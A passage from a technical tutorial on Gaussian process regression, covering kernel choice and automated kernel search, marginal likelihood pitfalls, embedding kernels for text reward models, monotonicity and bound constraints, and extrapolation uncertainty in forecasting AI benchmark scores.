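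That error bar is too narrow because the slope was estimated from two noisy scores but treated as known. Lloyd and colleagues point out that averaging over an unknown mean function is equivalent to keeping a zero mean and changing the kernel. For an unknown straight line, this means adding the linear kernel to the squared-exponential one (last row of the table), which gives a prediction of 2.65 ± 2.62. The centre is similar to the previous forecast's, but the error bar is more than two and a half times as wide.

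Fitting the mean function to the data also makes the marginal likelihood misleading. With the mean fixed at $0.5 + 0.5x$, the two scores are 1.8 times as probable as under the linear kernel, which is better than any row in the table. The complexity penalty, $\log|K + \sigma_n^2 I|$, does not contain $m$, so making the mean function more elaborate does not increase the penalty. In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) trained a small neural network as the mean function by maximising the marginal likelihood. It overfitted the training points and gave poor, overconfident predictions outside them. A mean function is much safer when it comes from another source, such as a trend measured on an earlier family of systems.

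### Searching for a kernel automatically

Duvenaud and colleagues automated the choice. Their search fits a few base kernels to the data and keeps the best. It then tries every way of adding a base kernel, multiplying by one or replacing one with another, keeps the best result, and repeats. It ranks kernels by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where lower is better:

$$\text{BIC} = -2\log p(y) + m\log n$$

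Here $m$ is the number of fitted settings and $n$ is the number of measurements. With 100 measurements, each extra setting has to raise the log marginal likelihood by at least 2.3 to be worth including.

They tested the search on data from seven known kernels, with 300 points each. When the signal was ten times as strong as the noise, it found all the relevant structure in all but one case. With equal signal and noise, it mistook a sum of two smooth kernels for a smooth kernel times a periodic one, and so found a cycle that wasn't there. When the noise was ten times as strong as the signal, it mostly chose very simple kernels, and twice found no structure. On the airline data, it forecast better than linear regression and several fixed kernels, whether it trained on the first tenth of the series or the first nine tenths.

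A kernel search can only find patterns that its building blocks can express. A record of the sun's output since 1610 is flat from 1645 to 1715, when sunspots were extremely rare, and sums and products of the base kernels could not represent this flat period compactly. Lloyd and colleagues added changepoints to the building blocks, and the new search dated the flat period to 1643–1716.

*Adaptive Kernel Design for Bayesian Optimization Is a Piece of CAKE* (Suwandi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor, CAKE, that uses a language model to propose kernels. GPT-4o-mini receives the measurements so far, along with existing kernels and their scores, and combines two kernels or replaces part of one. CAKE uses the kernels for Bayesian optimisation, in which a GP chooses each new trial in a search for the best input. On 15 standard test functions, CAKE left an average of 13.6% of the initial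 gap to the optimum, compared with 17.5% for the next-best method, 19.1% for Duvenaud's search and 21.1% for a fixed Matérn kernel. Over 60 tuning tasks, it also reached the highest average accuracy for each of five types of machine-learning model, and it did best at tuning two simulated controllers and designing a photonic chip. Each step took 8.3 seconds, compared with 0.6 for a fixed kernel.

These results are good evidence that CAKE helps find good inputs quickly, but weak evidence about extrapolation, because every search stayed inside a fixed range and no test checked the error bars outside it. The advantage also seems to depend on the number of inputs. CAKE's test functions had two to five inputs, and its largest tuning problem had 14. *Automated Kernel Discovery Towards Understanding High-dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Yun, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 methods on five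 problems with 100 to 6,392 inputs. CAKE's average rank was 9.8, behind a plain squared-exponential kernel at 6.6. Yun, Shin and colleagues attribute CAKE's poor rank to the long lists of numbers in its prompts, in which a language model struggles to find a pattern. Their own method, which asks a language model for new kernel formulas without showing it the measurements, had an average rank of 1.2.

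A language model that isn't restricted to sums and products can write invalid kernels. *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (Suwandi, Yin and Murphy, 2026) found that 22% to 58% of freely written kernels that passed numerical checks on random inputs failed later checks with inputs of a different scale or dimension. Its coding agents therefore write only parts of a kernel, such as a transformation of the inputs, and a fixed program assembles the parts in ways that guarantee validity. On test functions from families not used in the search, this reduced prediction error by about 8% compared with recombining standard kernels. Duvenaud's search and CAKE did about as well as the recombination.

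### Why the marginal likelihood often can't decide

Most of these searches rank kernels by some version of the marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues use a standard identity to show what it measures:

$$\log p(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Each term in the log marginal likelihood scores a prediction of one measurement from those before it. The terms depend only on the measured inputs, so two kernels that agree on every pair of those inputs have the same marginal likelihood, however much they differ elsewhere.

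Such pairs are easy to construct. For example, we can add a sharp changepoint to the linear kernel at $x = 3$, after which a squared-exponential kernel takes over. Our two scores lie below the changepoint, so the matrix $K$ and the marginal likelihood don't change, but the forecast at $x = 5$ is now 0.00 ± 1.00 instead of 3.07 ± 1.27. The two kernels would still have the same marginal likelihood if we added a million more scores below $x = 3$.

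Even when kernels differ on the data, the marginal likelihood can rank them in the wrong order. Wilson and Adams drew 100 points from a GP with a Matérn kernel and fitted three kernels to them. The log marginal likelihood was −133 for the spectral mixture, −138 for the true Matérn kernel and −140 for the squared-exponential. The BIC would rank the true kernel first, because it penalizes extra settings and the spectral mixture had about twelve, while the Matérn had only two. That penalty doesn't help with the changepoint at $x = 3$, though, because someone could fix its position in advance, leaving no extra setting to penalize.

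One partial remedy is to keep only the later terms of the sum, which Lotfi and colleagues call the conditional marginal likelihood. They use it to measure how well a model predicts new data after learning from some. If we arrange the measurements in order of compute, each remaining term also tests a short extrapolation. Our example has one such test. From the first score alone, the linear kernel predicts a second score of 1.43 ± 0.90 and the squared-exponential kernel predicts 0.55 ± 0.87. The actual score was 1.5, so the linear kernel predicted it better, but this tests only one step beyond the data and we want a forecast three steps beyond. Yun and colleagues instead leave out each measurement in turn and predict it from all the others. That guards against overfitting, but most of the omitted points have neighbours on both sides, so it mainly tests interpolation.

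Related problems can provide a tougher test. In the 2026 work with coding agents, the search for a kernel used atmospheric records of three gases that had mostly risen, and the kernels were then tested on four-year stretches of three other records. Two of these, for the refrigerants CFC-11 and CFC-12, rise and then decline. With a long length scale, the squared-exponential kernel can carry a trend some way before it returns to the mean, and here it continued the trend straight past the turn with a narrow error band. The agents' kernel, a Matérn kernel plus a constant and some very slow waves, gave a prediction that levelled off, with a wider band that contained the readings. The researchers had chosen it for its results on separate stretches of the first three records. Another kernel did best on the third test gas, which only rises, but did worse than the chosen one on every stretch of the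 CFC records, so a kernel's success on one kind of trend is limited evidence of how well it will predict another.

### Kernels for text

A GP reward model for text usually represents each response by its embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers from a language model, and applies a kernel to the distance between embeddings. This assumes that responses with nearby embeddings have similar rewards.

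In high dimensions, randomly chosen points are nearly all about the same distance apart. In a $D$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the typical distance is about $\sqrt{D/6}$, and with 1,000 dimensions, nearly all pairs are between 12.4 and 13.4 apart. Under a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 1, such points are practically uncorrelated, so the GP falls back on its prior almost everywhere. Yun and colleagues build on the remedy of expecting length scales to grow in proportion to $\sqrt{D}$. If the length scale equals $\sqrt{D}$, a typical pair has a correlation of 0.92 in any number of dimensions. Real embeddings are not spread evenly through a cube, so the problem is probably milder for text, but the length scale still has to suit the distances between them.

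The harder problem is that responses with similar meanings can differ in quality. Das, Trivedy and colleagues (2025), in *A Semantically-Aware, Kernel-Enhanced, and Divergence-Rich Paradigm for Direct Preference Optimization*, also treat closeness in meaning as a guide to quality, though they don't use a GP. When they train a language model on preferences, they add a term based on how similar each response's embedding is to the prompt's. They report better results on 12 data sets. Similarity to the prompt can help identify responses that address the question, but these include confident wrong answers.

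The answers "this drug is safe in pregnancy" and "this drug is unsafe in pregnancy" differ in one word. If their embeddings are a tenth of a length scale apart, their correlation under a squared-exponential kernel is 0.995. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, a label of 2.0 on the correct answer leads the GP to predict 1.81 ± 0.32 for the wrong one. If the wrong answer's true reward is −2.0, the prediction is twelve standard deviations too high.

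Labelling the wrong answer as well barely helps. Given labels of 2.0 and −2.0, the GP predicts 0.10 ± 0.22 and −0.10 ± 0.22, because the kernel makes the two rewards almost perfectly correlated and the difference between the labels is fitted as noise. A shorter length scale would separate the two answers, but it would equally separate the correct answer from harmless paraphrases at the same distance.

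If the conclusion is easy to extract, we can fix this by multiplying the embedding kernel by one that equals 1 when two answers reach the same conclusion and 0 when they don't. Labeling the correct answer then doesn't change the prediction for its one-word opposite, which stays at 0.00 ± 1.00 until someone labels it. This suits mathematics, where a program can compare final answers, but it is harder to apply to an essay, which may have dozens of claims that matter. The other option is to train a network so that its internal distances reflect reward, but this creates other problems with uncertainty.

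### A procedure for choosing

1. **Decide what should happen far from the data before fitting anything.** A benchmark score might return to an average, continue a trend or level off. To check that the kernel expresses this, calculate its prior at the forecast point. For $1 + xx'$ at $x = 5$, the prior is 0 ± 5.1 in log-odds, or success rates from 0.6% to 99.4%. Then shift the baseline of $x$ and see whether the forecast moves.

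2. **Use a separate kernel for each belief and add or multiply them.** Remove one part at a time and refit. If the forecast depends on a part that hardly improves the fit, it rests on an assumption and needs a justification from outside the data.

3. **Fit the settings, then test at the edge.** Hold out the most extreme measurements in the direction of the forecast, at a distance as close to the real one as the data allow. Count how many fall inside the intervals. Where similar problems have known outcomes, repeat the test on those.

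4. **Refit with rival kernels that pass the same tests.** Compare their forecasts at the target. If they disagree, report the disagreement or average over it. Giving the linear and squared-exponential kernels equal prior weight in the compute example produces 1.88 ± 1.90, wider than either alone.

5. **For text, test pairs that differ by one decisive word.** Take correct answers, reverse them with the smallest possible edit, and compare the predicted difference in reward with the true one. If the predictions are close together and the error bars are small, the embedding does not contain what the reward depends on in a form the kernel can use.

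## Encoding constraints such as bounds and monotonicity

We often know things about a function that none of these kernels can express. A success rate can't go below 0% or above 100%, and we may be confident that it never falls as training compute grows (monotonicity). Forecasters assume monotonicity whenever they fit a rising sigmoid to scores against compute or a monotone spline to task length. Constraints like these are most useful where there are no data, because they can exclude values that the kernel alone would allow.

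### A floor and a ceiling

Suppose we know that the score at $x = 2$ is exactly 1.5 in log-odds, a success rate of 82%, and we want the success rate at $x = 5$, with a thousand times the compute. Whatever the kernel, monotonicity sets a lower limit of 82% and the bound sets an upper limit of 100%. If the score at $x = 2$ were noisy, the lower limit would be uncertain too. With the earlier noise variance of 0.1, the range within one standard deviation would be 77% to 86%.

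The kernel still decides which part of that interval is likely. To impose $f(5) \ge f(2)$ on a GP, we take the bell curve for $f(5)$, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, cut off everything below 1.5 and rescale the rest. Swiler, Gulian and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Constrained Gaussian Process Regression*, give the mean of such a truncated Gaussian, which here is

$$\mu + s\,\frac{\phi(\alpha)}{1-\Phi(\alpha)}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1.5-\mu}{s}$$

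where $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area to its left. The table gives the results for two of the earlier kernels, using only the score at $x = 2$.

| Constraint | Squared-exponential: log-odds at x = 5 | 90% interval | Linear: log-odds at x = 5 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound only | 0.02 ± 1.00 | 16% to 84% | 3.30 ± 1.34 | 75% to 99.6% |
| Bound and monotonicity | 1.94 ± 0.39 | 82% to 94% | 3.54 ± 1.15 | 86% to 99.6% |

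Without the constraint, the squared-exponential GP gives only a 7% probability to a score of 1.5 or more. The constraint keeps just that part of the bell curve, most of which is close to 1.5. The linear kernel already gives a 91% probability to a rising line, so the constraint hardly changes its forecast.

### Transforming the output

The compute example models log-odds, so after the sigmoid, every function the GP can produce stays within the bounds at every $x$. The GP calculation itself doesn't change. Swiler and colleagues describe a common variant that uses $\Phi$ instead of the sigmoid. A function that rises before either transformation still rises after it, so we can impose monotonicity on the log-odds.

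If a system passes 20 out of 20 tasks, its observed log-odds are infinite, so we can't enter them as a measurement. We could instead model the number of passes, using the sigmoid to give the probability of passing each task, but then the posterior is no longer Gaussian. We could also replace the Gaussian noise with a distribution that stays within the bounds. According to the survey, a beta distribution generally worked better than a truncated Gaussian.

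The bounds also have to be right. If 5% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a perfect system will score about 95%. On a test with four options per question, a system that tends to choose plausible wrong answers can score below the 25% expected from guessing, so 25% is not a firm floor either.

### Virtual observations of the slope

The slope of a GP with a smooth enough kernel is also a GP, and we get its covariances by differentiating the kernel:

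$$\text{cov}\big(f'(x), f(x')\big) = \frac{\partial k(x,x')}{\partial x}, \qquad \text{cov}\big(f'(x), f'(x')\big) = \frac{\partial^2 k(x,x')}{\partial x\,\partial x'}$$

We can therefore estimate slopes from measured scores, and vice versa. With the two earlier scores, 1.0 at $x = 1$ and 1.5 at $x = 2$, the squared-exponential GP predicts a slope of −0.81 ± 0.81 at $x = 3$, which implies only a 16% chance that the success rate is rising there.

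*Gaussian processes with monotonicity information* (Riihimäki and Vehtari, 2010) encodes monotonicity by adding virtual observations to the data. We choose some points $x_i$ and act as if we had observed a positive slope at each one. The likelihood of that observation is $\Phi(f'(x_i)/\nu)$. With the paper's setting of $\nu = 10^{-6}$, this is practically 1 for a positive slope and 0 for a negative one. Each virtual observation adds a row and a column to the covariance matrix, so with $n$ scores and $m$ virtual points, computation time grows like $(n+m)^3$.

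A virtual observation has little effect more than a few length scales away. In the two-score example, adding one at $x = 1.5$, between the scores, leaves the forecast at $x = 5$ at 0.01 ± 1.00. Putting it at $x = 3$ instead raises the forecast to 0.53 ± 0.95, which is still well below the score at $x = 2$. To enforce the floor at $x = 5$, we need closely spaced points extending out to $x = 5$, not just inside the data range.

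Enforcing a constraint at points outside the data can improve a Gaussian process's (GP's) extrapolation. Swiler and colleagues fitted a GP to ten measurements between 0.2 and 0.8 and enforced an equation for the function's curvature at ten more points spread between 0 and 1. The constrained GP was more accurate outside the measured range than an ordinary one.

Agrell (2019), in *Gaussian Processes with Linear Operator Inequality Constraints*, gives a procedure for placing virtual observations. It finds the point where a violation is most likely, adds a virtual observation there, and repeats until the constraint holds with a chosen probability at every point. Finding the most likely violation is easy with one input variable, but with five, even a search over 2,500 random candidates missed some of the worst points.

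### Constrained coefficients

Splines can enforce a constraint everywhere in a range. In the version that Swiler and colleagues describe, due to Hassan Maatouk and Xavier Bay, the function consists of straight segments that meet at evenly spaced knots. A GP describes the heights of the knots, $\xi_0, \dots, \xi_M$. The function between two knots always lies between their heights, so it never falls if

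$$\xi_{i+1} \ge \xi_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

and it stays below a ceiling if every height does. With one input, the function is convex if each step between knots is at least as large as the one before. *Positive, monotone, and convex Gaussian process regression with Laplacian eigenfunctions* (2026) builds functions with the same kinds of shape from smooth waves instead of straight segments.

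The guarantee holds only up to the last knot, so a forecast at $x = 5$ needs knots that reach that far. With several inputs, the knots must form a grid. Twenty knots per input means 8,000 heights for three inputs and 3.2 million for five, and the amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of heights. Splines are practical for a curve of score against compute, but not for a reward model whose inputs are embeddings.

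### Equations and symmetry

If we know an equation that the function satisfies, we can often build it into the kernel without adding data points. Adding, subtracting and differentiating are linear operations, and applying one to a GP gives another GP. The new GP's kernel comes from applying the same operation to the original kernel twice, once with respect to each input.

We can use this to fix the zero point of a reward. Choose a reference response $x_0$ and model $g(x) = f(x) - f(x_0)$, whose kernel is

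$$k_0(x,x') = k(x,x') - k(x,x_0) - k(x_0,x') + k(x_0,x_0)$$

Every function from this GP gives the reference response a reward of exactly 0, with no uncertainty.

Preferences have a symmetry of their own. If $d(a,b) = f(a) - f(b)$ is how much better response $a$ is than response $b$, then $d(b,a) = -d(a,b)$. This property is called antisymmetry, and the same rule gives a kernel that enforces it:

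$$\text{cov}\big(d(a,b),\, d(a',b')\big) = k(a,a') - k(a,b') - k(b,a') + k(b,b')$$

Swapping $a$ and $b$ reverses every sign, so a label that $a$ beats $b$ also counts as a label that $b$ loses to $a$. An ordinary kernel on pairs doesn't enforce this, so the model could predict a 70% chance that $a$ wins when $a$ is listed first and a 60% chance that $b$ wins when $b$ is listed first.

This kernel also makes $d(a,b) + d(b,c)$ equal $d(a,c)$, so it still treats cyclic preferences as noise. We can allow cycles and keep antisymmetry by putting a GP $h$ on ordered pairs and modelling $h(a,b) - h(b,a)$. But if annotators tend to favour whichever response they read first, their choices aren't antisymmetric, and the model needs a separate term for position.

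### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint gives violations zero probability, while a soft one allows some violations. Agrell adds noise to the virtual observations, so the noise level controls how strict the constraint is. Zero noise makes it hard, more noise makes it softer, and infinite noise removes it.

Kochan and Yang (2024), in *Gaussian Process Regression with Soft Inequality and Monotonicity Constraints*, keep the posterior Gaussian. To make a function positive, they look for kernel settings that fit the data well and also satisfy

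$$\text{mean} - 2 \times \text{standard deviation} \ge 0$$

at chosen points. This limits the chance of a violation at each point to about 2%. For monotonicity, they apply the same idea to the slope.

This method can go wrong far from the data because it can only change the GP's settings. Suppose we require the log-odds at $x = 5$ to be positive in the two-score example, which means a success rate above 50%. Of the four length scales tried earlier, only 100 satisfies this condition, so we would have to treat the function as practically constant just to encode a modest belief about the success rate.

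| Method | What it can enforce | Where it holds | Hard or soft | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed output | Bounds | Everywhere | Hard | Gaussian before the transformation, if the noise is |
| Virtual observations | Bounds, monotonicity | Chosen points | Either | Not Gaussian |
| Splines | Bounds, monotonicity, convexity with one input | Everywhere between the end knots | Hard | Not Gaussian |
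| Restricted settings | Bounds, monotonicity | Chosen points | Soft | Gaussian |
| Special kernel | Linear equations, symmetry | Everywhere | Hard | Gaussian, if the noise is |

### Why inequalities need sampling

A multivariate Gaussian conditioned on a linear equation is still Gaussian. A linear inequality cuts off one side of the distribution and leaves it lopsided. We can compute the mean and variance with the truncated Gaussian formula if there is only one inequality, but there is generally no closed formula for many correlated ones, so we have to estimate them from random samples.

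The simplest way to impose constraints on a GP is to draw functions from the unconstrained GP and discard those that violate a constraint. If a share $p$ of the draws passes, each accepted sample takes $1/p$ draws on average. When Agrell estimated a function of four inputs from 40 measurements and 80 virtual points, $p$ averaged about $4 \times 10^{-34}$, far too small for this method to be practical. A specialised sampler produced 10,000 valid samples in about 25 seconds. The constraints cut the average width of the 95% intervals from 0.99 to 0.54, but when Agrell replaced the truncated distribution with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance, the width was 0.83.

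In *Fast Gaussian Processes under Monotonicity Constraints*, Zhang, Everink and Jørgensen (2025) used optimisation to generate each sample. Their method adds random noise to the data and to the prior mean, then finds the non-negative slopes that fit best. The samples are almost independent, whereas most samplers produce long runs of similar values. They also sped up two older methods with a better sampler and compared all three on a simulated epidemic, where the number of people removed from the outbreak rises with both time and infectiousness. The comparison used 64 measurements and 64 virtual points.

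| Method | Mean squared error | Average width of 95% intervals | Effective samples per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.0091 | 0.178 | – |
| Truncated Gaussian | 0.0012 | 0.041 | 0.93 |
| Negative slopes set to zero in the likelihood | 0.0031 | 0.060 | 0.0008 |
| Optimisation | 0.0010 | 0.038 | 8.2 |

Optimisation was about nine times as fast as the truncated Gaussian here. On a heat-flow problem with three inputs and 128 virtual points, it was only 1.7 times as fast and slightly less accurate.

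The faster method also gives a different answer from truncation because, with a single constraint, the optimisation moves each invalid draw to the boundary instead of discarding it. In the floor-and-ceiling example with the squared-exponential kernel, this would put a 93% probability on a success rate of exactly 82%, while truncation spreads the probability between 82% and about 94%. Both methods respect the constraint, but their error bars don't mean the same thing.

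### Two tests

Agrell's simplest test used an S-shaped function of one input between 0 and 1, with seven noiseless measurements at inputs between 0.225 and 0.6. The GP had a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 0.1 and a prior standard deviation of 0.5. Agrell required the function to rise everywhere and to stay between 0 and a gently rising ceiling. To satisfy these constraints with 99% probability at every input, the procedure needed 17 virtual points for monotonicity but only 3 for the bounds. One point at the left end was enough for the lower bound, because a rising function that starts above 0 stays above 0.

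At $x = 1$, four length scales beyond the last measurement, the unconstrained GP has returned to its prior of 0.00 ± 0.50. The constraints confine the function to the range between the last measurement, 0.86, and the ceiling at $x = 1$, 1.24. The function's true value there is 0.98, almost two standard deviations above the unconstrained prediction. The constraints work very well here, but Agrell knew the function and chose constraints that it satisfies.

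*Monotonic Gaussian process for physics-constrained machine learning with materials science applications* (Tran, Maupin and Rodgers, 2022) tested Riihimäki and Vehtari's method on three data sets, one of which recorded how many loading cycles a steel survives before it breaks. An ordinary GP and a monotone GP were trained on 12 noisy results at stresses of 469 megapascals (MPa) or more, then used to predict the logarithm of the lifetime for 13 results at 427 MPa or less. The root-mean-square error was 183 for the ordinary GP, which made its predictions useless, and 2.0 for the monotone one. An error of 2.0 still means the predicted lifetime is wrong by a factor of at least seven. Below about 350 MPa, the monotone GP's predictions started to move in the wrong direction, because the effect of its virtual points had faded.

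The other two data sets came from simulations and already followed a clear monotone trend, and on these the constraint slightly reduced accuracy. $R^2$, the share of variation that the predictions explain, fell from 0.9730 to 0.9661 for the growth of metal grains and from 0.9895 to 0.9860 for stress in a deformed steel. Tran and colleagues attribute the loss to approximations in the method. On the grain data, the two GPs made nearly the same predictions, but the monotone GP had much narrower error bars.

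They attribute the narrower error bars to virtual observations acting as extra data. This justifies narrower error bars if the constraint is true, but $R^2$ doesn't measure whether they are the right width. For Agrell's function of four inputs, the constraints made the intervals much narrower but hardly improved their calibration. The squared errors differed from the stated variances by a factor of about 21 without the constraints and 17 with them.

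### When more is not better

Many plausible monotonicity constraints are false outside the range where people have checked them. Annotators may prefer longer answers up to a few hundred words, because very short ones leave things out, but lose patience when longer ones get repetitive. If every labelled answer has fewer than 300 words, the data will support the rule that longer is better. A reward model that applies this rule must give a 2,000-word answer at least as much reward as an otherwise similar 300-word one. The rule also prevents the longer answer's error bar from extending below the shorter answer's reward, so lowering the reward for uncertain answers may do little to discourage padding.

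Capabilities can also fall with scale, which researchers call inverse scaling. For example, when asked to finish a famous proverb with an unusual word, a larger language model may do worse because it has memorised the usual ending more firmly. Suppose the success rate drops from 82% at $x = 2$ to 40% at $x = 5$. The squared-exponential GP without the constraint has a 90% interval of 16% to 84%, which contains the true value. With the constraint, the interval is 82% to 94%, and the GP gives the true value zero probability.

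Within the range of the data, a false constraint can move an estimate away from the truth while narrowing its error bar. Suppose the true scores of a smaller and a larger system are 1.5 and 0.5, and our measurements match them exactly. With a noise variance of 0.1 and a very wide prior, the estimate for the larger system is 0.50 ± 0.32. If we require the larger system to be at least as good as the smaller one, the estimate becomes 1.08 ± 0.23, which is about two and a half standard deviations above the true score.

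Refitting the noise variance would hide part of the conflict between the constraint and the data. Even in an example where the constraint was true, adding it raised Agrell's estimate of the noise variance from 0.040, the correct value, to 0.053. A false constraint would probably raise the estimate further, because the GP can fit real declines only as noise.

Before imposing a constraint, we can calculate its probability under the unconstrained GP. In the two-system example, the probability that the larger system is at least as good fell from 50% before the measurements to 1.3% after them. By Bayes' rule, the data are about 40 times less probable if monotonicity holds than under the unconstrained GP. We need both probabilities because a low probability alone is not evidence against a constraint. The constraints on Agrell's function of four inputs were all true, yet their joint probability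 was about $4 \times 10^{-34}$, mainly because there were 80 of them.

Agrell suggests another check: loosen the constraints by adding noise to the virtual observations, and see how the probability of the data changes. Loosening true constraints generally made the data less probable, but loosening a false constraint that forced a rising function to fall did not. Neither check can detect a constraint that fails only outside the range of the data.

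Sometimes we can replace a doubtful constraint with a weaker one. *Learning Personalized Thermal Preferences via Bayesian Active Learning with Unimodality Constraints* (Awalgaonkar, Bilionis and colleagues, 2019) models how satisfied office workers are at different room temperatures, assuming only that satisfaction has a single peak somewhere between 20 and 28 °C. Asking workers to compare two temperatures was impractical, because the room took about half an hour to change and they would forget how the first one felt. The researchers instead asked whether they wanted it warmer, cooler or the same, and treated the response as the sign of the satisfaction curve's slope. The method found the preferred temperature after 5 to 11 responses. The same approach could work for length, with the sign of the slope coming from annotators who mark each answer as too short, too long or about right, instead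 of from an assumption.

If we can't test a constraint where it matters, we can average the forecasts with and without it. Suppose that, after seeing the score at $x = 2$, we are 90% sure that the success rate at $x = 5$ will be at least as high. We then give the constrained forecast from the squared-exponential kernel a weight of 0.9 and the unconstrained one a weight of 0.1. The 90% interval at $x = 5$ is 50% to 94%, compared with 82% to 94% if we treat the constraint as certain.

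## Finding how far outside the data the assumptions reach

Every forecast beyond $x = 2$ in the compute example has depended on an assumption that we could not test with the two scores, such as a kernel, a mean function or monotonicity. We can measure how much an assumption constrains extrapolation by how far apart two functions that satisfy it, and agree perfectly wherever there are data, can be at a distance $d$ from the nearest data. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, call the largest possible gap the extrapolation uncertainty.

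### How far apart two fitting functions can be

Two straight lines that agree at two points are the same line, so the gap between them is 0 at any distance.

Now suppose only that the function's slope never exceeds $L$ in either direction, which is called a Lipschitz condition. Both functions have the same value at the last data point, and over a distance $d$ each can rise or fall by at most $Ld$. The largest possible gap is therefore $2Ld$, which occurs when one rises and the other falls as steeply as allowed. If $L$ is 0.5 and $d$ is 3, the largest gap is 3.

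If we assume only that the function never falls, one function can stay level while the other climbs, and the gap between them has no upper limit.

In the compute example, the last score is a log-odds of 1.5 at $x = 2$, and the target is at $x = 5$, a distance of 3. If the score is exact, a slope limit of 0.5 allows log-odds from 0.0 to 3.0 at the target, or success rates from 50% to 95%. Also assuming monotonicity narrows the range to 82% to 95%.

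A gap of zero means that the data determine the forecast if the assumption is true, but it is not evidence for the assumption. Assuming a straight line is much more restrictive than assuming a limited slope.

Assuming that the function suits a particular kernel gives no finite gap until we also limit the function's size. Each kernel has its own measure of size, the norm. For a function made of kernel-shaped bumps, $f(x) = \sum_i a_i k(x, x_i)$, the norm is

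$$\|f\| = \sqrt{\sum_i \sum_j a_i a_j\, k(x_i, x_j)}$$

With a prior variance of 1, a single bump of height 3 has a norm of 3. In *Let Time Tell*, Cho (2026) shows that the gap for functions whose norm is at most $B$ is $2B$ times the GP's standard deviation, calculated as if the measurements had no noise. Under a stationary kernel, which depends only on the distance between inputs, this standard deviation can't exceed its prior value, so the gap stops growing. The table uses the measurement points of the compute example.

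| Assumption | Gap in general | d = 1 | d = 3 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope at most 0.5 | $2Ld$ | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Norm at most 2, squared-exponential kernel | Grows to $2B$ | 2.96 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Never falls | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

At a distance of 1, the norm limit allows more disagreement than the slope limit, but at a distance of 10 it allows less than half as much. The norm limit is tighter there because a fixed norm rules out functions that keep increasing, not because of any evidence about distant inputs.

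Cho shows that a squared-exponential kernel can follow a trend only with functions whose norm grows at least in proportion to the length of the period. The norm needed therefore keeps rising after the error bar has levelled off. Cho studied monthly handgun background checks in the United States to predict how the series would have continued without a Supreme Court ruling. A trend scaled to unit variance needed a norm of 3.52 under the squared-exponential kernel, but only 0.96 under a sum of squared-exponential, periodic and linear kernels. Ignoring measurement noise, one GP standard deviation covers the worst-case error for a norm of 1, so with the squared-exponential kernel alone it would be about 3.5 times too small for this trend.

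In Cho's simulations, the combined kernel's 95% intervals for the next 12 months had at least 95% coverage on three kinds of trend, with between 12 and 120 months of training data. A regression with a straight trend and a yearly cycle had coverage well below 95%. On the real series, the true values fell outside the regression's intervals in 58% to 67% of the months tested before the ruling, and never fell outside the GP's. Those forecasts were only one month ahead, so they provide little evidence about longer forecasts.

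### Noise that carries information past the edge

Shen and Meinshausen found an exception to the infinite gap for monotone functions. Suppose the noise disturbs the input before the function acts on it, so that $y = g(x + \eta)$. For example, some AI developers use their compute more efficiently than others, so a system at $x = 2$ might perform like a typical one at $x = 2.3$. Some results at the edge of the data are then values of $g$ beyond that edge. If $g$ is smooth and always rising, and the noise has no upper limit, the full distribution of results within the data determines the distribution everywhere, so the gap is zero.

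Very large disturbances are rare in finite data, which limits how far beyond the data the assumptions reach. Shen and Meinshausen trained networks to predict one air pollutant from another, using only the lowest quarter of the input pollutant's readings. Their method predicted well for some distance beyond those readings, while predictions from ordinary regression with the same networks scattered widely.

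If the noise is added to the function's output, as in $y = g(x) + \eta$, the gap stays infinite. The error from testing a system on a limited number of questions is of this kind, so we can't learn anything about larger systems from it.

### The constant that data cannot supply

Forecasting with a norm limit requires choosing its value, $B$. If both scores in the compute example are exact, the smoothest function through them, as measured by the squared-exponential kernel, has a norm of 1.50. The data therefore rule out any $B$ below 1.50 but set no upper bound on it.

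| Assumed limit B | Possible log-odds at x = 5 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 0.02 | 50% |
| 2 | −1.30 to 1.33 | 21% to 79% |
| 3.5 | −3.14 to 3.18 | 4% to 96% |

Continuing the straight line to 3.0 at $x = 5$ requires a norm of at least 3.34. Limits of 2 and 3.5 both allow a perfect fit to the scores, but only the second allows this continuation.

More scores below $x = 2$ wouldn't establish an upper limit on the norm, because a bump of height 10 centred on $x = 8$ has a norm of 10 but changes the function at $x = 2$ by less than a millionth. Similarly, the two scores show that the slope must reach at least 0.5 somewhere, but they can't establish an upper limit on it.

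These constants matter because the best-known guarantees for GP predictions depend on them. The usual GP interval treats the function as a random draw from the prior. A guaranteed bound treats it as fixed and unknown, and limits the error at every input at once. One version is

$$|f(x) - \mu(x)| \le \beta \sqrt{v(x)}, \qquad \beta = B + \frac{R}{\sigma_n}\sqrt{\log\left|I + \tfrac{1}{\sigma_n^2}K\right| + 2\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}}$$

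where $R$ limits the size of the noise (for Gaussian noise, it is the standard deviation) and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. With the earlier noise variance of 0.1, a norm limit of 2 and $\delta = 0.05$, $\beta$ is 5.2, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary 95% interval. At $x = 5$, the guaranteed range runs from 0.5% to 99.5%. Nobody could object to that forecast, and nobody could use it.

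### The dispute over safe Bayesian optimisation

Engineers use such bounds in safe Bayesian optimisation, for example to tune a robot's controller by trying only settings that the GP indicates are safe. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, examined SafeOpt, the standard algorithm for this, and its variants. Every implementation that they knew of replaced $\beta$ with a rule-of-thumb value such as 2, 3 or 4.

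With $\beta$ set to 2, SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on a function with a norm of 10. With a guaranteed bound and the true norm, it never did. With the same bound but the norm set to 2.5, 1,338 runs were unsafe, although the guarantee would have allowed only about 100. The guarantee therefore depends on someone supplying the right norm.

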